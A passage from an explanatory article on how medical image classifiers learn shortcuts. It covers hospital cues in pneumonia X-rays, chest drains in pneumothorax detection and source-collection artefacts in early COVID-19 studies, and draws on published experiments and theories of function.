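With equal pneumonia rates, the network did about as well at Indiana as on the pooled X-rays. The more unequal the rates, the better it did on the pooled X-rays and the worse it did at Indiana. The last two rows are the most informative, because the researchers had reversed the natural pattern so that the hospital with the older and sicker patients had less pneumonia, and the pooled AUC still rose. A network that only gave higher scores to sicker-looking patients would have done worse on those sets. This is good but indirect evidence that the pneumonia networks used the hospital,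 since nobody tested a network on X-rays of the same lungs with a different hospital's marks on them.

The results at Indiana are less certain because there were only 39 cases there. The confidence intervals for the most unequal training set (0.552 to 0.730) and the equal one (0.645 to 0.819) overlap. The researchers reported tests comparing each network's two AUCs, but none comparing the networks with one another at Indiana. Still, all four networks trained on unequal rates did worse there than the one trained on equal rates.

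A fixed amount added to the score of every X-ray from a given hospital would not explain why the networks did worse, because it leaves the ranking within that hospital unchanged, just as ink on every mole in a set leaves the AUC unchanged. Two things could explain the fall. Indiana's X-rays may have resembled Mount Sinai's to varying degrees, which would have added noise to the scores. Or the networks may have learned less about lungs because recognizing the hospital had already removed much of the loss. The muzzle weight in the wolf calculation stopped growing for the same reason.

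These five networks were experiments, and the researchers expected the unequal sets to produce the fault, much as Ribeiro's group expected their husky classifier to learn snow. The network trained on all the X-rays from both hospitals is different, since the unequal rates in its training data came from the hospitals themselves. (Some datasets take all their diseased images from one source and all their healthy ones from another, which makes the link perfect.)

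### The metal markers

The evidence about the markers comes from a separate experiment, in which Zech and colleagues trained another network to identify the hospital instead of the disease. It correctly identified the hospital for 99.95% of the NIH X-rays, 99.98% of Mount Sinai's and 95.6% of Indiana's. They divided 100 of the NIH images into 49 regions each and made heatmaps of how much each region contributed to the prediction. The corners contributed especially strongly, and in some images the most influential spot was a small metal token that technicians put in the corner to show the patient's left or right side.

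The network could identify the hospital without the token. On average, 36 of an image's 49 regions were each enough for it to identify NIH with at least 95% certainty, and no image had fewer than 21 such regions. The researchers suspect that it detected subtle differences in how hospitals take, process and compress their images.

Accounts of the 2018 study usually merge the network that identified hospitals with the one that predicted pneumonia. Geirhos and colleagues describe a pneumonia classifier that learned to identify hospitals, for example from the metal token, and made reasonably good predictions "without learning much about pneumonia at all". *RoentMod* lists markers for the patient's left side among the well-established shortcuts for predicting disease. But no experiment in the 2018 study tested whether a pneumonia network responded to the token. Within Mount Sinai, the pneumonia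 network trained on both hospitals had an AUC of 0.805, while the one trained at Mount Sinai alone had 0.802. The jointly trained network therefore distinguished Mount Sinai patients with pneumonia from those without it about as well as a network that had no hospitals to compare.

Some of that ability might also have come from cues other than the lungs, because images can differ between departments of the same hospital. Another network could tell without error whether a portable X-ray at Mount Sinai came from an inpatient ward or the emergency department. The two used scanners from different manufacturers, and the hospital's archive stored the emergency department's images with black and white reversed, which the researchers noticed only when they looked through the images by hand. Pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1%) than in the emergency department (32.8%). But nearly all the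 portable X-rays came from the wards, so ranking them by department would give an AUC of only about 0.51, and that cue can't account for much of the 0.805.

### A network can contain the hospital without using it

Later studies have confirmed that chest X-rays carry strong traces of the hospital they came from. Compton, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *When More is Less*, trained networks to detect diseases on one or two of four public collections of chest X-rays at a time. A simple classifier using these networks' features could tell any of the hospitals apart almost perfectly, including hospitals the network had never seen. The same features gave only 70–80% accuracy on the diseases the networks were trained to detect. A network trained to recognise hospitals could distinguish two of the collections from the other two with 99.6% accuracy using only an 8-by-8-pixel patch at the centre of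 the image, where no marker would be.

Such results do not by themselves prove a shortcut. *Site Is Decodable Before Pretraining* (2026) reports that the source of a brain scan can be read from the features of an untrained network. The source's imprint on the scan is strong enough that even random weights preserve it. On a selected-effect account, a feature like that does not have the function of detecting hospitals, because nothing selected it for doing so. It could acquire that function only if training made use of it.

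*Can You Trust Frozen Hematology Foundation Models under Acquisition Shift?* (2026) illustrates the difference between containing information about the scanner and using it. It examines 11 networks that turn pictures of blood cells into features. The scanner could be identified from the features of all 11, but how easily it could be identified had almost no relation to how badly the networks did on pictures from elsewhere (a correlation of −0.09). Scanners can still matter a good deal. In *Pathology Foundation Models are Scanner Sensitive* (2025), most of the networks tested grouped tissue slides by scanner instead of by specimen, and a correction that made their features depend less on the scanner also improved their predictions about a cancer gene.

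Achara and colleagues propose a way to test whether a network uses a suspected cue. They train one network on the disease, a second on the cue, and a third on the disease with the cue balanced out, then compare which image regions matter most to each network's predictions. If the first network's ranking of regions resembles the second's more than it should, the first is probably using the cue. They tried this with patient sex as the cue, but nobody seems to have tried it on the pneumonia networks with the hospital as the cue.

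### Hip fractures

Several of the same researchers next studied a single hospital system. In *Deep learning predicts hip fracture using confounding patient and healthcare variables*, Badgeley, Zech and colleagues (2019) used 23,602 hip X-rays from Mount Sinai, 3% of which showed a fracture. Their network identified fractures with an AUC of 0.78. It could also identify the scanner model (AUC 1.00) and, to some extent, whether the doctor had ordered the X-ray as a priority (AUC 0.79).

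To see what the 0.78 depended on, they chose test patients without fractures who matched the fracture patients in more and more respects. A cue that is equally common in both groups can't help separate them.

| Patients matched on | AUC for fracture |
|---|---|
| Nothing (random choice) | 0.77 |
| Age and sex | 0.76 |
| Those plus weight, pain and recent falls | 0.67 |
| Those plus scanner, department and other hospital variables | 0.52 |

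With everything matched, the network did no better than chance. *SHORTKIT-ML* cites this study for the claim that scanner identity predicted hip fractures with perfect accuracy, but what the network predicted perfectly was the scanner, from the X-ray. Even all the hospital variables together reached only 0.89 in predicting fractures.

The network's design made this outcome likely. They took a network trained on everyday photographs, left its features unchanged, and reduced them to the ten numbers that captured most of the variation between X-rays. They then fit a simple fracture classifier to those numbers. The scanner was the best predictor of eight of the ten. The numbers were unlikely to preserve a fine crack in a bone, so this classifier was in much the same position as the one that had to tell wolves from huskies using early-layer features.

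An Australian network did much better on the same test. Its developers trained it on more fractures, cropped each image to the hip joint, and used a far higher resolution. Its AUC was 0.99 before and after matching, although there were fewer variables to match on. Scanner cues are easy to learn, but a network that can detect the fracture itself doesn't have to depend on them.

In *SpurBreast*, Won, De Neve and colleagues (2025) deliberately arranged breast MRI scans so that every training image with a tumour came from a scanner with one magnetic field strength and every image without a tumour came from a scanner with another. People can't see the difference in the images. The networks were 99% accurate on new images with the same arrangement but 52–55% accurate on images without it. Networks trained on randomly chosen patients were around 80% accurate on images without the arrangement. When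 the researchers linked tumours to the patient's ethnicity or menopausal status instead, accuracy stayed at about 70%. How much a network relies on a cue therefore depends on how easily it can pick up the cue, as well as how strong the link is in the data.

*MIMM-X* (Fay, Reguigui and colleagues, 2025) used a weaker link, training a network to tell younger from older people by their brain scans when 90% of each age group came from one of two national studies and 90% were of one sex. Accuracy was 96.3% on scans with the same pattern, 70.2% with no pattern and 27.2% with the pattern reversed. The network had therefore learned something about ageing brains, but the study and the person's sex usually outweighed it when they conflicted. Rebalancing the training data, or penalising the network for mixing information about age with information about study and sex, raised accuracy on the reversed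 scans to about 82%.

Adding data from more hospitals doesn't fix this by itself. In 47 of 108 comparisons, Compton and colleagues found that adding a second hospital's X-rays to the training set lowered accuracy for the worst-served group of patients, even though the test X-rays came from that same second hospital. Equalising the two hospitals' disease rates helped in 45 of those 47 cases, but the result beat training on one hospital in only 33. *Photoacoustic device fingerprints induce bias in deep learning models* makes the similar point that, in a newer kind of imaging, more devices help only if diseased and healthy patients are spread evenly across them.

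### What the hospital is worth as evidence

So far "shortcut" has suggested a cue that has no business in the decision. For the pooled X-rays, though, the hospital is excellent evidence, and Bayes' rule says how good. In its simplest form the rule is

odds after a finding = odds before it × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how many times more common the finding is in people with the disease than in people without it. The odds of pneumonia before the finding depend on the hospital. At Mount Sinai, 14,515 X-rays were labelled pneumonia and 27,881 were not, so the odds were 0.52. At NIH, the odds were 1,353 to 110,767, or 0.012, about 43 times lower.

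Suppose that a cloudy patch in the lung has a likelihood ratio of 5.

| | Odds before | Odds after | Probability of pneumonia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mount Sinai | 0.52 | 2.60 | 72% |
| NIH | 0.012 | 0.061 | 6% |

The same patch on an X-ray should lead to very different conclusions at the two hospitals. An NIH patient would need a finding with a likelihood ratio of 43 to reach the 34% probability of pneumonia that a Mount Sinai patient has before anyone looks at the X-ray.

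A network can lower its training loss by taking an X-ray's hospital into account. Cross-entropy is lowest, on average, when the score for an image equals the share of such images that carry the label. If the network gave every X-ray in the pool the same score, the best choice would be the overall rate of 10.3%, with an average loss of 0.331. If it gave each X-ray its hospital's rate, the average loss would be 0.224. The hospital alone therefore removes about a third of the loss, and even a network with perfect knowledge of lungs would lower its loss further by using it.

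### A shortcut, or the task done well?

One can argue that the network did its job. It learned to estimate how likely an X-ray from this pool was to be labeled "pneumonia", and the best possible estimate uses the hospital. Doctors do the same when they consider how common a disease is among their patients. Badgeley and colleagues accept part of this argument. They say that a network working entirely on its own can benefit from such variables, and that it doesn't matter whether anyone knows. Developers of risk models even supply the hospital openly. *ARMD-Predict* (2026) describes models trained on data from four hospitals to predict which antibiotics will fail, with the hospital as an input. Including it added less than 0.001 to the median AUC, and the released models leave it out.

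On this view, if an NIH patient with a cloudy patch and pneumonia gets a score of 6%, that isn't necessarily a mistake, just as a forecast of a 6% chance of rain isn't necessarily wrong when it rains. The score would be a mistake only if far more or far fewer than 6% of NIH patients with such a patch had pneumonia. Compton and colleagues measured accuracy in the worst-served group, which counts against a network whose scores are accurate probabilities, because sick patients at a hospital with little disease will often fall below the threshold. They call the hospital link spurious because it doesn't reflect a physiological relationship and has no predictive power within a hospital. Both points are true, but neither is a reason to ignore the hospital if the task is to estimate risk across the pool.

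The opposite answer starts from what the model's makers wanted. John Zech, the first author of the 2018 study, wrote in a blog post, *What are radiological deep learning models actually learning?*, that a pneumonia model should identify patterns in the lung that indicate an active infection. Signs of which hospital took the X-ray are not such patterns. Radiologists also already know which hospital they work in, so they can count that fact twice when they use the model's score, like the doctor who took a ruler-based score as a second opinion.

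In the cloudy patch example, a Mount Sinai doctor sees a score of 72%, far above the pool's average of 10.3%, and takes it as strong new evidence. The doctor combines it with the hospital's own rate using Bayes' rule and gets 92%, when the right answer was 72%. A doctor at NIH sees a score of 6%, which is below the pool's average, and takes it as evidence against pneumonia. That doctor lowers the estimate from 1.2% to about 0.6%, even though the patch had made pneumonia five times more likely.

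In practice the harm may be smaller. Badgeley and colleagues simulated a doctor who treats the network's score as independent of what is already known about the patient. The simulated doctor had an AUC of 0.84, compared with 0.86 for a model that took the overlap into account. When hospital variables were included, the AUCs were 0.90 and 0.91. But AUC only measures ranking, and the doctors in the example misjudge probabilities. Some evidence also suggests that networks help least where doctors are already worried. Wang (2025), in *Revisiting Performance Claims for Chest X-Ray Models Using Clinical Context*, found lower AUCs among patients who were more likely to be ill before the X-ray, and attributed this to their images being harder to classify.

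Another weakness in the argument that the network did its job is that a positive label didn't always mean pneumonia. Part of the difference in the hospitals' rates of positive labels was real, because most of Mount Sinai's X-rays were portable scans of inpatients too unstable to travel to the radiology department. But Mount Sinai's software also labelled an X-ray positive whenever the radiologist explicitly mentioned pneumonia as a possibility, a looser standard than at the other two hospitals. Zech and colleagues can't say how much each factor contributed. If only half of the positive labels at Mount Sinai were real pneumonia, a patient there with the cloudy patch would have roughly a 51% chance of having it, but a network that had done its training task perfectly would still give a score of 72%. To that extent, identifying the hospital helped the network predict the software's labels, when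 people wanted it to predict pneumonia.

A theory of function alone doesn't settle which of these answers is right. On a selected-effect account, a feature that responds to the hospital has that function either way, because training favoured the response. Whether this helps the whole network do its job depends on whether the job was to estimate risk in this pool or to find infected lungs. Shea's account allows both, as it did for the stars and moons. For the network trained on both hospitals, the makers' purpose seems clear enough, since Zech and colleagues described the task as screening for pneumonia and treated the hospital as a confounder. That makes the network's use of it a shortcut. If an insurer had trained the same network to forecast costs at the same two hospitals, relying on the hospital would not be a fault.

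The complaint would return if the insurer bought a third hospital. The network would not have learned that hospital's pneumonia rate, and would score its patients as if they came from whichever of the first two hospitals its X-rays resembled. Cues that reflect common medical practice, such as the chest tubes doctors use to treat a collapsed lung, raise a different problem, because they may work at new hospitals and still be of no use to a doctor.

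## Collapsed lungs and chest drains

In a pneumothorax, or collapsed lung, air leaks into the space between the lung and the chest wall, and the lung shrinks inwards. Doctors often treat it by passing a tube called a chest drain through the chest wall to let the air out. The drain is usually much easier to see on an X-ray than the faint edge of a collapsed lung, so a network trained to detect pneumothorax can learn to detect the drain instead. Such a network would work best on treated cases, which are usually harmless, and would be more likely to miss untreated ones, which can be fatal.

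### Why so many of the images show treated patients

Much of the evidence comes from the NIH chest X-rays that the pneumonia study used. The radiologist Luke Oakden-Rayner (2019), in *Exploring large scale public medical image datasets*, reported that 80% of the images labelled pneumothorax showed a chest drain. In many of these the lung didn't look collapsed, probably because the drain had worked.

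Hospitals repeatedly X-ray patients who have chest drains to see whether the lung is recovering. In the NIH collection, the 7% of patients with more than ten X-rays each supplied 45% of the images. Someone whose lung collapses may therefore appear once without a drain and many times with one, always under the same label. Boland and colleagues note that other popular collections also contain many images taken after treatment.

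Oakden-Rayner accepted that the label is "technically true" of these patients, but asked what a network could be expected to learn from such images "other than the appearance of chest tubes".

### Hidden stratification

Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019) called the general problem hidden stratification in *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*. One label covers several kinds of case that nobody has recorded separately, and a classifier may do badly on some of them without the overall score showing it. For example, a network for detecting hip fractures caught 98.1% of all fractures but only 90.0% of the subtle ones, which were 38 of the 643 fractures.

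The subtle fractures were simply harder to see, but for pneumothorax the researchers suspected a shortcut. A radiologist looked through the mistakes of a network that John Zech had trained on the NIH images to reproduce a well-known classifier. Many of the pneumothoraces the network missed were in patients without chest drains. The radiologist then recorded whether each pneumothorax image in the test set showed a drain.

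| Pneumothorax images tested | AUC |
|---|---|
| All | 0.87 |
| With a drain | 0.94 |
| Without a drain | 0.77 |

The researchers also had a program group together pneumothorax images that had similar features in the network. Drains appeared in 17% of the images in the group with the most errors and 84% of those in the group with the fewest. Developers without drain labels could use this method to discover a problem, though someone would still have to look at the images to see what each group had in common.

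The paper says 80% of the pneumothorax images show drains, which doesn't quite fit the AUCs. If all three AUCs use the same negative images, the overall AUC is an average of the other two, weighted by the share of positive images in each group. With 80% drains it would be 0.91, whereas the reported 0.87 implies about 59%. *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP* (Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues, 2026) lists drains in 1,692 of the 2,665 pneumothorax images in its NIH test set, or 63%. The 80% may describe a different sample, but on either figure most of the positive images show a treated patient.

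### A cue that works at other hospitals

In *Detecting Shortcuts in Medical Images* (2022), Jiménez-Sánchez, Juodelyte and colleagues looked for the same pattern in CheXpert, a public collection from Stanford Hospital. Two data science students with no experience of medical images learned to recognise drains from published guides, then labelled images independently and discussed their disagreements. They continued until they had 300 pneumothorax images with drains.

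The researchers trained networks only on Stanford images and tested them on images from Stanford and NIH. Each test set had 300 pneumothorax images and 300 images with neither a pneumothorax nor a drain. These are the average AUCs for networks trained on 24,000 images:

| Pneumothorax images in the test | Stanford | NIH |
|---|---|---|
| All with drains | 0.85 | 0.81 |
| Half with drains | 0.81 | 0.74 |
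| None with drains | 0.77 | 0.66 |

The networks did worse at NIH, but the gap between patients with and without drains was larger there than at Stanford. *Beyond Distribution Shift* (2023) also reports closely reproducing the original NIH result, using drain labels from a detector trained on a third collection.

An external test could easily miss this problem. A developer who tested the Stanford networks on NIH patients with drains would get an AUC of 0.81, the same as on the mixed Stanford images, and might conclude that the networks worked equally well at both hospitals. If 63% of the pneumothorax images had drains, the AUC at NIH would be about 0.75. The developer could mistake that for an ordinary drop at a new hospital and not notice that the AUC was 0.66 for patients without drains.

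Zech and colleagues anticipated this in their 2018 pneumonia study. They noted that chest tubes were common in the NIH images labelled pneumothorax, and warned that a network that had learned to detect tubes might wrongly clear a patient who came to an emergency department with a collapsed lung and no tube. They added that models that exploit common medical practice "may even generalize well but ultimately have limited clinical utility".

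Testing a network on images from other hospitals can expose reliance on signs of a particular hospital. It may not expose reliance on chest drains, because doctors almost everywhere use them to treat collapsed lungs. A network that relies on drains could therefore score well at other hospitals while recognizing only cases that doctors have already begun to treat.

### Is the drain really responsible?

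The AUCs for patients with and without drains don't prove that a drain raises a network's score. Doctors tend to drain large collapses and leave small ones to heal, so the patients without drains may be harder to diagnose.

Wrong labels could also explain much of the gap. When Oakden-Rayner checked the NIH labels, only 60% of the pneumothorax images without drains seemed to show a pneumothorax. Suppose that the other 40% are really negative and the network scores them like any other negative image, so that its AUC on them is 0.5. Its AUC on the real cases, A, then follows from

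0.6 × A + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.77

which gives A = 0.95, about the same as for patients with drains. However, he checked only 50 images labelled pneumothorax, so the 60% may rest on about ten images. If 80% of the labels were right, A would be 0.84, and more than half of the gap would remain.

Random label errors can pull an AUC towards 0.5 but not below it, so a result far below 0.5 would be much better evidence. Kina and Petersen got such a result after training networks on X-rays arranged so that 75% of the pneumothorax images had a drain and most of the others didn't. Their AUC of 0.226, mentioned at the start of this article, means that a patient with a drain and no pneumothorax usually got a higher score than a patient with a pneumothorax and no drain. The researchers set the strength of the correlation themselves, so the experiment shows what such training can do, not how strongly the NIH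 network relied on drains.

*From Clinical Intent to Clinical Model* (Zhao, Cornejo Merodio and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which clinicians tell a coding agent, a program that writes and tests software, what classifier they want. Before the agent corrected for drains, 40% of the pneumothorax classifier's false alarms were on images with drains. If drains had played no role, the figure would have been about 16%. Some of these images may have shown a real pneumothorax, since radiologists often don't repeat a known diagnosis in later reports, but that is unlikely to explain the whole difference.

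*Slicing Through Bias* (2024) reports that networks trained on CheXpert detected pneumothorax significantly better in one sex than the other, but that the difference was no longer significant once the researchers balanced the data for drains. The difference may therefore have arisen because the networks relied on drains, which were not equally common in men and women.

Pedersen and colleagues found a much smaller gap. They trained simple classifiers on the features of MedCLIP, a network that had learned from X-rays and medical reports, and got AUCs of 0.840 with drains and 0.812 without. But they seem to have compared patients with drains only with each other, and did the same for patients without drains. If every image in a group has a drain, the drains don't change the ranking, so a classifier could rely heavily on drains and still show almost no gap.

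Their drain labels are also doubtful. For the pneumothorax images, they used labels from *Augmenting Chest X-ray Datasets with Non-Expert Annotations* (2023), whose agreement with experts ranged from moderate to almost perfect. For the other images, they used a detector trained on those labels. It flagged drains in 46% of the test patients without pneumothorax, which seems high, but it also missed a drain in three of the five images the researchers looked at.

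### Reducing a network's reliance on drains

In *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026), Fel, Kowal and colleagues looked for drain features inside a network and then discouraged a classifier from using them. They used 1,152 CheXpert images, half with both a pneumothorax and a drain and half with neither, so both cues predicted the label equally well. They trained a simple classifier on the features of a network that others had trained on medical images, and left that network unchanged.

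1. They broke the network's activity down into 12,288 features and kept the 120 that best separated the two groups of images.
2. A language model described what each feature responded to and scored how likely it was to be a shortcut. It had no access to the drain labels.
3. From the high-scoring features, they estimated the directions in which the network's activity changes when a shortcut is present.
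4. They added a penalty to the loss that grows as the classifier's output becomes more sensitive to changes in those directions.

One feature responded to a tube running diagonally across the lung. When the language model looked for any cue that wasn't itself evidence of pneumothorax, it also picked out features for heart-monitor leads, printed text and the edge of the image.

The test set had 25 patients for each combination of pneumothorax and drain. After ordinary training, the classifier's accuracy in its worst group was 33.3%. Training on data in which drains and pneumothorax were unrelated gave 56.0%, and some versions of the penalty matched or exceeded that. But 56% of 25 patients is 14, and guessing would get 12 or 13 right on average. The penalty mostly removed the reliance on drains, but the classifier was still poor at recognising collapsed lungs.

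The drain feature in this experiment existed before anyone trained the classifier on pneumothorax labels, just as an untrained network already represented the source of a brain scan. On a selected-effect account, training on those labels could therefore give a function only to the classifier's use of the feature.

### What a true label leaves out

In an invented collection of 1,000 X-rays, 100 are labelled "pneumothorax". Of those, 20 show a collapsed lung and no drain, 40 show a drain and a lung that is still partly collapsed, and 40 show a drain and a lung that has recovered. Among the other 900, 18 show a drain placed for another reason, such as fluid around the lung. The table shows how well four rules would do if a network applied them without error.

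| The network answers "pneumothorax" if it sees | Answers that match the label | Untreated patients found |
|---|---|---|
| A drain | 962 | 0 of 20 |
| A collapsed lung | 960 | 20 of 20 |
| Either | 982 | 20 of 20 |
| A collapsed lung and no drain | 920 | 20 of 20 |

The last rule picks out exactly the patients whom an emergency department needs to find, but it matches the labels least well. Even a perfect reader of lungs matches them slightly less well than a drain detector that never finds a new case, because of the 40 patients whose lungs have recovered. Training counts the lung reader's low scores for these patients as errors, which pushes the network towards using the drain.

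The best rule uses both cues and finds all 20 untreated patients, so learning about drains needn't be harmful in itself. The problem is that a real network detects drains easily but has difficulty detecting collapsed lungs.

More careful labelling wouldn't solve this. A radiologist could check all 100 positive labels and change none, because each of those patients was diagnosed with a pneumothorax. On the 40 images that show both a collapsed lung and its treatment, the labels don't distinguish a network that recognises collapsed lungs from one that recognises treatment. They also don't separate diagnoses already made from those still needed, a distinction that comes only from the purpose of early detection.

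On Neander's account, the drain feature is for detecting drains. A ruler at least reflects a clinician's suspicion before the diagnosis, but a drain is inserted after the diagnosis and can outlast the collapse it treats, so it is hard to argue that the network detects a collapsed lung by detecting the drain. On Dretske's stricter notion of indication, a drain doesn't indicate a collapsed lung, since doctors also use drains for other conditions.

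On Millikan's account, the feature's signal can again mean "labelled pneumothorax" if its consumer is the rest of the network. If the consumer is a doctor looking for new cases, there are no past successes for the feature to explain, because whenever it correctly raised the score, another doctor had already found the pneumothorax and put in the tube. A predator's odour, by contrast, reaches the salamander in time to be useful.

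Similarly, on Shea's account, the feature can represent pneumothorax if the task was to match the labels, but not if the task was to find untreated patients, because the feature never helped find them. On Cummins's account, the feature contributes to a high AUC on the NIH images but does not help diagnose a patient who has just arrived with a collapsed lung.

### Did the makers intend more than they labelled?

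One could reply that critics added early detection as a purpose. The makers labelled images "pneumothorax" whether or not the patient had been treated, so perhaps they only wanted a network that reproduces that label. *CheXpert* (2019) gives this some support. Its makers chose 14 findings for their frequency in radiologists' reports and their clinical relevance, and neither criterion distinguishes treated patients from untreated ones.

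But the reply doesn't excuse a network that relies on drains. Images of untreated pneumothorax have the same label, so giving one a low score is a mistake even if the makers only wanted the network to predict the label. The reply only makes the mistake seem less important, because most positive images show treated patients.

The makers' intentions also seem to have gone beyond the labels. CheXpert's makers included pneumonia, although it is a clinical diagnosis, as a label for images that suggested an infection. By the same reasoning, they probably wanted "pneumothorax" to label images that show one, and many images of treated patients don't show one. A recovered lung with a drain would then be a poor example of what they intended, but that wouldn't show that they wanted to find only new cases.

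The people who collect images and the people who build classifiers from them can also have different purposes. A drain would be a useful cue for a researcher searching an archive for patients who had ever had a pneumothorax. For a researcher who only wanted to compare two training methods on a standard dataset, matching the labels might be the whole aim. In that case, the high AUC wouldn't be evidence that the network could help in an emergency department.

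The purpose of the classifier that Zhao and colleagues describe is much clearer. After clinicians raised the problem of drains, the agent reduced the partial correlation between drains and the classifier's output (their correlation with other factors held fixed) from 0.53 to 0.07. The AUC for patients without drains improved in every group tested. In the user guide it wrote, the agent recommends the classifier for emergency and intensive care, and for checking patients after procedures that can puncture a lung, before anyone inserts a drain.

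The guide says that the classifier catches 68% of pneumothoraces in patients without a drain but only 55% in patients with one, and that nobody has validated it for patients with drains. Missing 45% of treated cases would be a serious fault if the classifier's purpose were to reproduce the label. For a classifier meant to find collapsed lungs before treatment, the 32% of untreated cases it misses matter far more.

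## COVID-19 and the source of the X-ray

Unlike chest drains, some of the cues that networks learned in early COVID-19 studies had nothing to do with medicine and came from how researchers had combined existing collections of X-rays.

### Infected patients from one collection, everyone else from another

In the spring of 2020, laboratory tests for COVID-19 were often scarce or slow, and many researchers tried to train networks to detect the disease on chest X-rays. Few X-rays of infected patients were public. Most studies used images from a GitHub repository that Joseph Paul Cohen and two co-workers had assembled from websites and figures in scientific papers, and used older collections for patients without COVID-19.

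Maguolo and Nanni (2020), in *A Critic Evaluation of Methods for COVID-19 Automatic Detection from X-Ray Images*, describe a typical study that took its 50 infected patients from Cohen's repository and its 50 healthy ones from a collection of children's X-rays. The study's network was 98% accurate. Ben Ahmed, Goldgof and colleagues (2021), in *Discovery of a Generalization Gap of Convolutional Neural Networks*, list twelve studies whose healthy patients were children aged one to five, while the infected patients were over 40 on average. A network could score very well on such data by using the size of the rib cage, and it would then classify almost every adult as infected.

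Even without the children's X-rays, the source of an image determined its label, because one collection contained only positive images and the others only negative ones. Knowing the collection could therefore remove all of the training loss, whereas knowing the hospital removed about a third of it in the study of pneumonia at two hospitals.

### Tests on other collections

In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (preprint 2020, journal article 2021), DeGrave, Janizek and Lee copied the methods of these studies to find out what such networks learn. Their first dataset had 408 X-rays from Cohen's repository and 112,120 from the NIH collection. The second, which they expected to contain fewer shortcuts, had 1,596 X-rays of infected patients and 96,270 others, all from the Valencia region of Spain and published by one research team. DeGrave and his colleagues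 trained networks on each dataset and tested them on both.

Ben Ahmed and colleagues ran a similar experiment, but compared COVID-19 with other kinds of pneumonia. They also cropped each image to a box around the lungs to remove dates, letters and arrows near the edges.

| Study | Infected patients from | Others from | AUC on new images from the same collections | AUC on other collections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
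| DeGrave and colleagues | Cohen's repository | NIH | 0.992 | 0.76 |
| DeGrave and colleagues | Valencia region | Valencia region | 0.995 | 0.70 |
| Ben Ahmed and colleagues | Hannover, Germany | NIH | 1.00 | 0.38 |
| Ben Ahmed and colleagues | Valencia region | Valencia region | 0.96 | 0.63 |

The near-perfect scores are suspicious because radiologists can't reliably diagnose COVID-19 from an X-ray alone. The Spanish data had much the same problem as the rest, since the infected patients came from several hospitals and the uninfected patients from only one, at a different time.

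The 0.38 is the most telling result, because it is well below 0.5, so something the network had learned pointed the wrong way.

A fall in AUC doesn't prove that a network used a shortcut, however. In *A retrospective study of deep learning generalization across two centers* (Menéndez Fernández-Miranda, Marqués Fraguela and colleagues, 2024), half of the images from each X-ray device showed COVID-19, so the device couldn't predict the diagnosis. The AUC of a network trained on images from one hospital's Fujifilm device was 0.10 lower at a second hospital with the same model of device and 0.19 lower on that hospital's Carestream device. It fell to chance on a General Electric device, which converts X-rays into brightness differently. Unfamiliar images may therefore explain part of the fall in the other two studies, but not why those networks did so well on familiar images.

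DeGrave and colleagues tested two other explanations for the gap. Simpler networks, which might have been less prone to learn shortcuts, did no better on new collections. The other explanation was that the X-rays in Cohen's repository showed unusually visible disease, since many had appeared in journals. But the gap remained when the researchers counted a Spanish X-ray as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19 on it.

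### Markers, shoulders and lungs

DeGrave and colleagues first used heatmaps to find out which parts of the image mattered. These sometimes highlighted the lungs, but they also highlighted places where radiologists don't normally look for COVID-19: the letters that mark a patient's left or right side, the edges of the image, the diaphragm and the outline of the heart.

The researchers then trained image generators, using a method called CycleGAN, to turn an X-ray of an uninfected patient into one that looked infected, and the reverse. It works as follows:

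1. A generator redraws X-rays from one group, and a second network learns to tell its redrawn images from real X-rays of the other group.
2. Training pushes the generator to produce images that the second network can't tell apart from real ones.
3. Another generator learns to turn the redrawn image back into the original. A penalty for failing to recover it discourages needless changes.

When the generator turned a negative image into a positive one, it made the lungs cloudier, as COVID-19 does. It also often added or removed side markers and changed the brightness at the borders of the image. The classifiers reliably gave the redrawn images the opposite diagnosis, so the generator had changed most of what they relied on. But it changed the lungs and the markers together, so this test can't show how much the classifiers relied on each.

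Editing single parts of an image can show how they affect a classifier's output. DeGrave and colleagues swapped the side markers between an infected and an uninfected patient's X-rays. The predicted log odds of COVID-19 (the natural logarithm of the odds) rose by 13.85 for the uninfected patient, multiplying the odds by about a million, and fell by 5.63 for the infected patient, dividing them by about 280. Swapping random patches of the same size had significantly smaller effects. The importance of a millionfold increase depends on the starting odds. It would raise odds of one in a million to about even, but odds of one in ten billion only to one in ten thousand.

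The position of the shoulders also affected the classifier's predictions. In the positive images, the shoulders tended to be at the top edge, and moving the collarbones and shoulders there in an uninfected patient's X-ray multiplied the predicted odds of COVID-19 by about 700.

DeGrave and colleagues conclude that only a minority of their networks' performance came from real signs of disease. They reason that about half of the performance disappeared on new collections, and that cues such as the patient's position, which also differed between groups in the other dataset, may account for some of the rest. The experiments support the claim that the networks relied heavily on shortcuts, but the share of performance due to real signs of disease is less certain, because an AUC isn't a sum of separate contributions from each cue.

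### X-rays without lungs

Maguolo and Nanni blacked out the centre of each X-ray and trained a network to identify the collection the image came from. The largest black square was 300 pixels wide, in images whose shorter side was 360 pixels, and hid most of the lungs. The network still distinguished Cohen's repository from the NIH collection with an AUC of 0.93, and from the other two collections with AUCs of 0.99.

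Like the skin lesion networks trained on images with the lesions hidden, this network shows what information was available, but not whether a classifier given the whole image would use it. The tasks are closer here than they were for skin lesions, though, because sorting the training images in the early studies by diagnosis or by source collection gave the same groups.

Maguolo and Nanni also trained networks to separate Cohen's images from two other collections, with the black squares still in place, and tested them on a third. The AUC was 0.68 or 0.62 when the third collection was of adults, and 0.42 or less when it was of children. The networks classified nearly every image as COVID-19. Maguolo and Nanni suggest that each large collection had a distinctive look but Cohen's images, which doctors around the world had uploaded, did not. The networks may therefore have learned to recognise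 the large collections and to classify everything else as COVID-19.

The unlearning methods that researchers tried on rulers and ink also fail on this kind of data. When the cue and the disease have identical labels, any feature that reveals one also predicts the other, so the methods cannot separate them.

### Infected and uninfected patients from the same hospitals

Castiglioni, Ippolito and colleagues (2021), in *Machine learning applied on chest x-ray can aid in the diagnosis*, avoided most of the problem by taking 250 infected and 250 uninfected patients from two hospitals in Lombardy. Their classifier's AUC was 0.89 in internal tests. At one hospital, however, the uninfected patients' X-rays dated from 2019. Of those 115 patients, 99 had stood for their X-rays, whereas 87 of the hospital's 115 infected patients had been X-rayed in bed. A classifier that used only this difference in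 position would have an AUC of 0.81 at that hospital.

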